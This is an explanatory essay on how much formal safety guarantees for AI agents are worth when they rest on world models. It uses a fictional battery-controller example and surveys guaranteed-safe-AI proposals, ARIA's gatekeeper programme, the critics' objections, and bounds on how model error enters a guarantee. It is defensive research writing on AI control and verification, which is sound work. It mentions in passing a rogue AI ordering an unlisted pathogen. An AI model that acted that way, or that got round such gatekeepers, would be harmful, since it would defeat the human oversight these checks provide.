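# How much a formal safety guarantee for an AI agent is worth when it rests on a world model

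## What a safety guarantee based on a world model says

A formal safety guarantee for an AI agent is a mathematical result, worked out before the agent acts, about how likely the agent is to break a safety requirement. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about systems. In the procedure described by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, engineers write a precise specification of what a system must do, and an algorithm searches for a proof that the system does it. Chip designers use such methods routinely, and Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the industrial users. The advantage over testing is that a proof can cover all of a system's possible runs at once, when most systems have far too many to test one by one.

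Proving that an agent running physical equipment is safe also requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the equipment and its surroundings respond to the agent's actions. The safety of an action depends on those responses, but a proof can only be about mathematical objects, so it is about the description somebody wrote.

### A battery as the running example

This example and its numbers are fictional. An AI agent controls a grid battery, a bank of lithium-ion cells that stores electricity when the grid has too much and returns it when the grid has too little. Once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, the agent sets the charging or discharging power and the speed of the cooling fans. Current heats the cells, and heat ages them and can in the worst case start a fire, so the operator requires that no cell exceed 45 °C. The operator has a guarantee that the probability of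 a violation is at most one in a million per day. Divided evenly among the day's decisions, that is about seven in ten billion per decision. If this bound held for the real battery, the first violation would take at least about 2,700 years on average.

To prove anything of this kind, the modeller first needs a list of states. A state describes the whole system at one moment, which here means the temperature and charge of every cell, the temperature of the outside air and the speed of the fans. An action is one of the agent's options, such as charging at full power. The transition probability p(s, a, s′) is the probability that the system will be in state s′ a minute after the agent takes action a in state s. If the hottest cell is at 41 °C and the agent charges at full power, the model might put the probability of 42 °C a minute later at 0.7, of 41 °C at 0.2 and of 43 °C at 0.1. For each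 state and each action available in it, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a table of transition probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, so if a cell's age affects how fast it heats up, the state has to include its age.

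A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Once the policy is fixed, the system moves from state to state by chance alone, so the model determines a single probability that some cell exceeds 45 °C before midnight. A real agent sees only sensor readings, not the cell's actual temperature, so a fuller model also describes how readings arise from states. The agent's policy then determines its next action from the history of readings and actions.

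### The parts of a guarantee

The usual scheme, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the agent's environment responds to its actions. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. If the model tracked only the average temperature of a rack, the specification could not include the requirement that no single cell exceed 45 °C.

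Some requirements need no world model. "Never draw more than 200 kilowatts" concerns only the agent's output, and an engineer can prove it from the control program alone. But the operator cares about the battery's temperature, and 200 kilowatts may be harmless on a cool morning but too much for a battery that is already warm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model becomes necessary when the claim is about outcomes rather than outputs.

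The verifier is the procedure that proves that the policy meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. When the specification does not hold, many verifiers return a counterexample, which for a yes-or-no property can be a single bad run. A single overheating run may not disprove a probability bound, since it is compatible with a rate of one in a million, so the usual counterexample to a bound is a set of bad runs whose combined probability exceeds it.

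A verifier is a large program and can be wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms that no one has noticed are unsound, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and faults in other people's software that the verifier relies on. A proof certificate deals with all four. It is compact evidence that accompanies the result and that a much simpler program can check. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) notes that a third party can then confirm the result whether or not the algorithm that produced it works correctly.

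For the battery, the certificate can be a table with one number x(s), between 0 and 1, for every state s. Each number is a proposed upper bound on the probability of a violation starting from that state. The checker confirms that x is 1 wherever a cell is above 45 °C, and that every other state satisfies

Σ p(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′) ≤ x(s),

where π(s) is the action that the policy takes in s and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the average of the table over the next minute's states, weighted by their probabilities, is no larger than the entry for the present state.

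This suffices by induction on the number of minutes left to run. With no minutes left, the probability of a violation is 1 in the violating states and 0 elsewhere, so it doesn't exceed the table entry for any state. If the same is true of the probability of a violation within n minutes, it is also true for n + 1 minutes, because the probability within n + 1 minutes is an average of those n-minute probabilities. It is therefore at most the average of the table entries, which the checker has already found to be at most x(s). The bound thus holds for any number of minutes. To get a bound per day, the modeller includes the minute of the day in the state and ends the run after minute 1,440. The guarantee then requires an entry of at most 0.000001 for every state in which a day can begin.

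Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. In state s, one action leads to states z, s and t with probability 1/3 each. The target is t, and from z the agent can avoid it for good. The proposed bounds are 0 for z, 1/2 for s and 1 for t. Their weighted average is 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 1/2, which is no more than the bound for s, so an agent that takes this action reaches the target with probability at most 1/2. For larger models, they wrote a checking program and used a proof assistant to prove it correct. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in their own code.

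The arithmetic can be about as trustworthy as anything in computing. However, the checker takes the transition probabilities in the inequality from the world model and doesn't test them against the real battery. If the model uses a probability of 0.1 where the real one is 0.3, every line of the check still comes out true.

### The guarantee as a conditional

The operator's full guarantee is that if the battery responds to the agent's actions as the world model describes, the probability that some cell exceeds 45 °C during a day is at most δ, where δ is one in a million. Wing writes the general form as E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies the property P in the environment E. Engineers include E to make their assumptions about the environment explicit, and they have to take E and P as correct when they verify the system.

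A proof can establish that the bound follows from the model. Whether the battery behaves like the model is an empirical question that the proof can't answer, however many people check it. If the battery behaves differently, the theorem is still true, but its bound of one in a million is no longer evidence about this battery. The true rate may be lower, because the modeller overestimated the heating, or far higher.

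Katoen (2007), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, gives an example in which three small processes share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. A model checker, a program that works through the states a model can reach, found a run in which x leaves the range 0 to 200: the subtracting process tests x at 200, the resetting process sets x to 0, and the subtracting process, relying on its old test, takes x to −1. Katoen's repair joins each test and the change that follows it into one indivisible step, which keeps x in range in the model. But model checking, as Katoen puts it, "verifies models and not realisations". In a real program, x stays in range if the compiler and the processor also carry out each test and change as one step, which the model assumes.

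The condition can be weaker than an exact match. Modellers often use a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The operator then only has to believe that the model allows whatever the battery does. Seshia and colleagues say this is common practice for device drivers and similar software, but they expect that for something like a car in rush-hour traffic, it would produce so many false alarms that the verification would be useless.

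The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that even a perfect world model would not ensure. The first is that the agent in operation follows the policy the verifier examined, which may not hold if the agent keeps learning. The second is that the specification captures what the operator cares about. For example, a cell with a manufacturing defect could catch fire in a battery that had never broken the 45 °C rule.

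### Verification and validation

Two fields that bear on this subject use the word "verification" differently. In formal methods, it means proving that a system satisfies a specification. In computational science, where people simulate airflow, crashes and reactors, it means checking that a simulation program solves its equations accurately. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides that work into code verification, which checks whether the program correctly implements the intended algorithms, and solution verification, which assesses how accurately the algorithms solve the equations for the quantity of interest. The terms "formal verification" and "numerical verification" distinguish the two fields' meanings.

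Validation compares a model with reality. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) write that the relationship between simulation and the real world is the issue in validation but "is not an issue" in (numerical) verification. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) adds that validation judges a model's accuracy for its intended uses. For example, a battery model that is accurate to within three degrees may be fine for planning electricity sales but useless for certifying a temperature limit.

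| Term | What it compares | In the battery example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal verification | The policy's behaviour in the world model with the specification | A proof that the violation probability is at most one in a million per day |
| Numerical verification | A program's output with the exact solution of its equations | A check that the heat-flow program behind the transition probabilities computes temperatures correctly |
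| Validation | The model's predictions with measurements | Temperature probes in the cells while the battery runs a known schedule |

Katoen also gives the software engineering usage, in which verification checks "that we are building the thing right" and validation checks "that we are building the right thing". Validation in this sense concerns the requirements, so a control system may be "verified and validated" even though no one has compared a physical model with physical measurements.

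### Four ways a world model can be wrong

Model error is any difference between what the world model predicts and what happens. It can enter in four ways:

- Wrong parameter values: the model has a cell's electrical resistance at 1.0 milliohm, but ageing has raised it to 1.3, so the same current produces 30% more heat.
- Wrong equations: the model gives each cell a single temperature, but under heavy load the core of a real cell is hotter than its surface.
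- Omitted variables or events: a cooling fan can fail, and the model has no state in which a fan has failed.
- A wrong match between sensor readings and model states: the sensor sits on a cool part of the casing and reads 39 °C while the hottest cell is at 44 °C, so the agent takes an action meant for a cooler battery.

These categories overlap. A clogged air filter can count as an omitted variable or as a wrong value for the cooling rate, depending on how one prefers to repair the model. Rounding errors and bugs in the simulation program can also corrupt the transition probabilities, and numerical verification is used to catch them.

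The National Research Council found that common practice was to trace uncertain inputs, such as parameter values, through a model to its outputs, with much less effort on other sources of uncertainty. One likely reason is that inputs are easier to test. An analyst can vary a resistance between 1.0 and 1.3 and watch the result, but can't vary an equation that is missing from the model. The Council gives the example of a simulation of an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. The simulation uses the conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy, which are hardly in doubt. It also assumes that the impact is violent enough for the metal to flow like a compressible fluid, which is true over a far narrower range of conditions. The prediction is good only where all of the assumptions hold. The same applies to the battery, where energy is certainly conserved but the formula for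 how much heat an old cell gives off at high current may come from tests on new cells.

Omissions are harder to find, because there may be no complete list to check the model against. For a self-driving car in city traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables a model would need. A battery in a fenced yard is much easier to model, but a single omission can still make the real risk far higher than the certified figure. Suppose the model omits fan failures, which happen once in ten years, and one failure in ten overheats a cell. That alone puts the violation probability at about 27 in a million per day, yet the certificate for one in a million still passes its check.

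## What the main proposals require of the world model

The battery's certificate passed its check even though the model left out fan failures. Anyone who wants to rely on such certificates has to say what a world model must include, who writes it and who checks it. Researchers have given quite different answers, and the British government programme set up to test the idea has changed direction since it began in 2024.

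### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" as the name for a family of approaches. Several of the paper's seventeen authors had already published proposals of their own, and the definition is loose enough to cover them. An AI system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier derives from a world model and a specification, under three conditions:

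- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative result, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges as the computer runs for longer.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates them.

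To meet the condition, the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the operating environment require. For a limit of 45 °C within one day, the battery's model must include the cells, the weather and the fans, but it can treat the age of the cells as fixed. It can be hard to tell what bears on the specification. Electricity prices affect the battery's temperature indirectly if the agent charges at full power whenever the price drops. An afternoon of unusual prices can then overheat the battery, so the model must include prices too.

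Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can put probabilities on the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a good basis for doing so. Their formal definition therefore lets a world model take a state and an action and return a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The battery's model put the probability of reaching 43 °C a minute later at 0.1. A model of this more general kind could give a range of 0.1 to 0.3, and the verifier would have to show that the policy is safe for every value in that range.

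Under the formal definition, a system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for its policy and model lies in a permissible range. This definition does not refer to the real environment, so a system with a badly wrong model can satisfy it. Only the informal condition that the model "should" cover all relevant effects rules out such a system, and the paper sets no accuracy threshold for meeting it.

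In return, the approach requires very little of the AI itself. The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI works inside, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are safe in the model. Proponents hope that the environment is easier to describe than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, where the rules are much simpler than any policy that plays well. Chess is a favourable example because its rules are correct by definition and nobody has to measure them.

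### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. Several levels use causal models, which describe both which things tend to occur together and what happens when someone intervenes in a system.

| Level | World model | Who builds it | How people can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
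| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | Nobody | They have no separate model to inspect |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | A learning algorithm | They can compare its predictions with observations, but can't read it |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A learning algorithm | They test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written |
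| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | People, possibly with help from machine learning | Experts in the field audit all of it |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Engineers, possibly with AI | They check the proof |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | They check a proof that covers all worlds |

The battery's 200-kilowatt limit belongs at Level 5 because it concerns only the agent's output and holds whatever the world is like. The 45 °C limit can't reach Level 5 because in some possible worlds the cells overheat even with the power off.

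A Level 1 model of the battery might be a neural network trained on years of temperature logs. It could predict very well, but nobody could tell by reading it whether it had learned anything about failing fans. At Level 3, battery engineers would go through the model piece by piece, and one of them might notice that it has no state in which a fan has failed, but only if they thought of that possibility.

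The levels rank kinds of checking, so a higher level need not mean better predictions. A Level 1 simulator may well be more accurate than a model simple enough for experts to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may trade off against ease of auditing for systems that include people, and suggest letting the model allow a range of human behaviour instead of predicting it.

Engineers already write models by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. The paper puts hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems high. Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to physical law, and such a proof is hard to imagine for an epidemic simulator, which is one of the paper's examples of a hand-written model.

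Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could, unaided, write an accurate enough world model for an AI that deals with the economy, an ecosystem or human users. They suggest that a language model could write the world model as a program, which would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the society around it. If the safety of an action depends on both models, the guarantee is only as trustworthy as the weaker one.

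### Laws of physics or weighted theories

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim for proofs in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that building AI that provably satisfies human requirements is the only path to safe and controllable artificial general intelligence, and that advanced AI will soon make this technically feasible. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means the laws of physics make the harm impossible, a far stronger standard than persuading a judge.

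In this proposal, the world model consists of physics and a description of the devices involved. It includes physics because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had simply assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan in which designers would start with simple parts such as sensors and memory, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on the proofs of the parts. To keep the calculations manageable, they would also use layers of approximate models, just as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

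Physics is the best-tested description of the world, so a model derived from it starts from very safe assumptions. But the laws describe how a system develops from a given starting point, and somebody has to find out what that starting point is. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. For the battery, physics can describe how heat moves through a cell of known composition, but not which cells left the factory with a defect.

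Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the paper, instead takes the model to be a set of theories, each with a weight. The weight is P(T | D), the probability of theory T given the available data D. Calculating these weights exactly usually takes far too much computation, so he plans to train a neural network to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at Level 2.

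Suppose that, after looking at the data, the modeller has three theories about the battery:

| Theory | Weight | Violations per million days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each cell heats evenly | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The core of a cell gets hotter than its surface | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Old cells give off far more heat at high power | 0.1 | 10 |

The overall probability of a violation is the weighted average, 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.21 in a million per day. This is above the operator's limit, even though the policy meets the limit under two theories that together have 90% of the weight. More than four fifths of the risk comes from the least probable theory. A modeller who kept only the most probable theory would have certified the policy, because the probability of a violation under that theory is 0.1 in a million per day.

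The weak point of this approach, unlike that of the physics-based one, is that a theory missing from the list gets no weight. If no theory on the list includes fan failures, those failures add nothing to the average. The neural network may also get the weights wrong. More computing power should improve its approximation, but won't add a missing theory to the list.

### ARIA's gatekeeper and its change of course

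The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, took up these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper, launched it. The plan in 2024 was to build a "gatekeeper". Innovate UK's notice of the first funding call, *Safeguarded AI*, describes this as an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

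Omohundro describes a gatekeeper in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an essay by Ammann, another co-author of the position paper. An AI may run any computation, but it has to produce a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little time or compute, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. For the battery, an AI might propose a new charging policy every evening along with a table of bounds. If the table passed its check, the policy would run the next day. Otherwise, the battery would stay on an older, more cautious policy.

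In April 2025, nine teams across the UK were starting on the programme's work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA was also choosing a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but it cancelled that plan later in the year. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team would have worked on now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into the tools themselves.

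ARIA then dropped a planned second call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment, as the battery's agent does. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, again gives fast AI progress as the reason. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat interface. This made sense if developers might keep the riskiest AI from general release, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis.

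Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and later moving into areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

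None of these documents gives the difficulty of building world models as a reason for the change, and it should not be read as an admission that nobody can build them. ARIA let the existing physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, run to their scheduled end. The new plan still includes a common modelling language for systems that mix software, continuous physical processes and chance. Dalrymple did mention in the interview that information technology has a practical advantage, because people find out much sooner whether something works.

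### Why software needs a narrower model

Software has another advantage, which matters more for the worth of a guarantee. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, suggests that a team might verify, among other programs, the network-facing part of a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. The assumed attacker is a stranger who can send the server any bytes.

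This assumption is a world model that can be justified without measurement. It contains no probabilities, and it allows every message, so it can't leave out a harmful one. This makes it a sound over-approximation, and it takes only one sentence to write. The proof can still succeed because the programmer decides how the server responds to each input.

The same approach doesn't work for the battery. A model in which any temperature may follow any other would allow everything the real battery can do, but no policy would be safe in it, not even leaving the battery switched off. To prove anything useful, the modeller has to rule out most of what is imaginable, and each exclusion is a claim about cells, fans or weather that needs evidence. A power grid is even harder to model because it adds other power stations, millions of customers and the people who run it.

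Proofs about software depend on assumptions about compilers and hardware. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. Processor designers typically specify how their chips should behave in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities in these documents are discovered when two chips behave differently. ARIA hopes to extend proofs to cover both compilers and hardware.

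The call also limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of sending data to a system. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or use physical side channels. By the call's estimate, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost. Because a specification may be incomplete, or a threat model may miss a real line of attack, the plan includes an independent team that spends one week in every eight trying to break the verified systems.

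Within those limits, verified software has a good record. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, put it into working vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and it withstood sustained attack by expert testers. The main obstacle was labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

AI is removing that obstacle. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Given a specification, AI systems could also write a program and its proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages used for this work.

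AI has since written far longer proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

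If AI can write a proof of that size and a computer can check it, the length of a battery certificate is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the certificate starts from a table of transition probabilities that someone had to obtain, whereas the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a line or two and needs no measurements to confirm that it is about the right numbers. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit these, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

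### Has the problem only moved?

Critics of the approach think this was always the hard part. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that a developer who has a world model, a specification and a verifier still has to convince everyone else that the model matches reality closely enough, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks formal verification is worth having as one method among several. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what might go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

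Andrew Dickson, another critic, whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof about the physical landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also argues that a useful proof would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need those. To show that a cell stays below 45 °C, it may be enough to know that it starts the day between 15 and 25 °C.

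Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which would require biology far beyond anything known today. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. This is far more realistic to prove, and it would stop a rogue AI from ordering an unlisted pathogen. But the board would have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof does not establish that it decides correctly.

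Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply mainly that it applies to every method of making AI safe. A developer who relies on testing assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, which can also be false. An operator who trusts the battery because it ran for a year without trouble is likewise making an unwritten assumption about the fans. With a world model, the assumptions are at least written down, so a regulator or a rival engineer can challenge them.

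This is right, but it shows only that critics also have to make assumptions, not that anyone can check a model well enough to support a figure of one in a million. The reply is also weaker for models low on the ladder, since a Level 1 simulator's assumptions are in the weights of a neural network, where no regulator can read them. Even a clearly written model makes explicit only what it contains, so an auditor can challenge the battery model's value for electrical resistance but will find nothing in it about fan failure.

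Dalrymple and colleagues' second argument is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in many of the scenarios that worry people most, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models too. A sceptic might answer that a plan can be dangerous even if it works only nine times in ten, and that certifying a risk of one in a million takes a far more accurate model than such a plan needs. The AI's knowledge of the world may also take a form that no person can audit.

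Ammann relies more on the point that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, however, the springs came with no certified bound on their error. The robot is evidence that a rough model can support good play in table tennis, where a mistake loses a point, but a safety guarantee requires more.

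In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another commenter thought it unfair to demand results less than a year after the position paper. ARIA's second round of physical applications might have produced some results, but it didn't go ahead.

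In the same discussion, a researcher who works on the approach offers a more modest defence, that the proofs confine any remaining error to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. It would help an engineer investigating an overheated cell to know that the arithmetic is not to blame. Hatfield-Dodds could accept all of this, since the objection is that the problem has moved to those two gaps.

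The critics' approach, threat modelling, also depends on someone's understanding of how the equipment behaves, and it produces a list of dangers without their probabilities. Testing alone can't supply those probabilities either. To be 95% confident that violations happen less than once in a million days, the operator would need about three million days without one, or some 8,200 years for a single battery. Anyone who wants assurance at that level has to reason from some model of the battery, however imperfect.

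The guarantee's value then depends on how much error it can tolerate before its number becomes meaningless. The critics don't say how much that is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula in a footnote, (1 − ε)^n, for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps.

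## How error in the model carries into the guarantee

If ε is one in ten thousand and n is 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, (1 − ε)^n is about 0.87. A policy that never overheats a cell in the model could still have a 13% chance of overheating one on any given day. These errors add up to enough risk to undermine the guarantee, even though few engineers would object to such a low error rate.

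Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula only as "a very simple example". The formula applies to a policy that is certain to meet the specification in the model, whereas the battery's certificate allows a small probability δ of a violation. It also doesn't define what counts as an error at a step when the model predicts only probabilities. If the model gives 43 °C a probability of 0.1 and the cell reaches 43 °C, that alone is not evidence of a mistake.

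### Running the model and the battery side by side

A standard measure of error for such a model is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. In the earlier example, the hottest cell starts the minute at 41 °C and the agent charges at full power.

| Temperature a minute later | Model | Real battery | Smaller of the two |
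| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 °C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 42 °C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 43 °C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model and the battery differ most on a rise to 43 °C, so the total variation distance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The overlap between the two distributions, shown in the last column, adds up to 0.8. Overlap and total variation distance always add up to 1, and Lobel and Parr (2024) use this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to track how far a model drifts from reality over many steps.

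The argument uses a coupling, which runs the model and the battery side by side and makes them agree as often as their probabilities allow. With probability 0.8, both move to the same temperature, drawn in proportion to the last column. With probability 0.2, the battery goes to 43 °C and the model goes to 41 °C or 42 °C with equal chance. Each still follows its own probabilities from the table, just as it would alone. For example, the battery reaches 43 °C with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the model reaches 42 °C with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

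Now let ε be the largest total variation distance for any state and action, and let both start the day in the same state. The policy chooses the same action for both, so they stay together for the first minute with probability at least 1 − ε. If they do, the same reasoning applies to the second minute, and so on. They are still together after n minutes with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As long as they are together, the battery can overheat only if the model does too, which has probability at most δ. Once they part, the argument gives no information about the battery, so it has to allow for a violation every time. Therefore

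real violation probability ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

The part that comes from model error is never more than nε, and is very close to nε when nε is small. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives this simpler form directly, by adding each step's new error to the error from earlier steps. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the sharper form for any property that depends on a fixed number of steps. Their result so also covers a rule such as "a cell that passes 43 °C must be back below 40 °C within ten minutes", provided the whole rule is about the same day.

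If the agent acts on sensor readings, each step has to include the reading, so errors in the sensor model count towards ε. If the model may start in the wrong state, the probability of that is another term in the sum.

Bian and Abate also show that no formula using only ε and n can give a tighter bound. In battery terms, their example is a model in which no cell ever overheats. The real battery behaves the same way, except that each minute, with probability ε, something outside the model makes a cell overheat at once. The violation probability is 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n in reality.

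For a particular battery, the bound may still be far too pessimistic. The omitted fan failures have a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per minute. Using that as ε raises the bound by about 274 in a million per day, ten times the 27 in a million that the failures actually add, because the coupling argument assumes the worst as soon as a fan stops. Errors can also be on the safe side. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which deals with learned models, notes that prediction errors can make a safety filter, a program that blocks risky actions, either too cautious or overconfident. Overconfidence is the dangerous case because an unsafe action may then look acceptable, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns. The total variation distance does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

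### One day of the battery

The next table gives the one-day bound, in violations per million days, for the operator's δ of one in a million and for a δ a thousand times smaller.

| Model error per minute, ε | Bound if δ = 10⁻⁶ | Bound if δ = 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 134,119 | 134,118 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,008 | 1,007 |
| 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Keeping the bound near one in a thousand requires an ε of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. To keep model error from adding more than another one in a million, ε has to be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That equals the operator's entire risk allowance per decision, so an unmodelled event with that probability could use up the allowance by itself.

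Once nε is larger than δ, proving a smaller δ helps little. In the first row, proving a δ a thousand times smaller lowers the bound of 134,000 violations per million days by one. An operator who can fund either a stronger verifier or a better model should choose the model, at least until nε falls to about the size of δ.

The error grows with n, so a shorter horizon may help. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the linear bound over a short horizon of H steps, for an agent that learns its model as it goes. Before each action, a program called a shield uses the learned model to compute how likely a violation is within the next H steps if the agent takes that action and then hands over to a cautious backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy takes over immediately. The check is valid if the total variation distance is at most ε′/H everywhere, because the model can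 then misjudge the risk over H steps by at most ε′. The theory assumes that a dangerous action leads to a violation within H steps, as when a car is already too close to the car ahead to stop.

But the shield makes a new check at every step, and the risks allowed at these checks must add up to no more than the total. Suppose the battery's shield looks 30 minutes ahead and divides a total risk of one in a million evenly among the day's 1,440 checks. Each check may then allow a risk of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the model error per minute can be at most a thirtieth of that, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This is stricter than checking the whole day at once. Goodall and Belardinelli call the even division overly conservative and describe better ways to allocate the allowed risk. Still, looking less far ahead does not by itself make a rough model good enough.

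With an ε of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per minute, the allowance for model error is about one in a thousand over a day but 31% over a year. It approaches 1 over longer periods, even if the certificate holds in the model for any number of minutes. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states whose behaviour differs by at most ε per step, however small ε is. With no time limit, the system reaches the target from one state with certainty, from another with probability 1/2, and from the third never.

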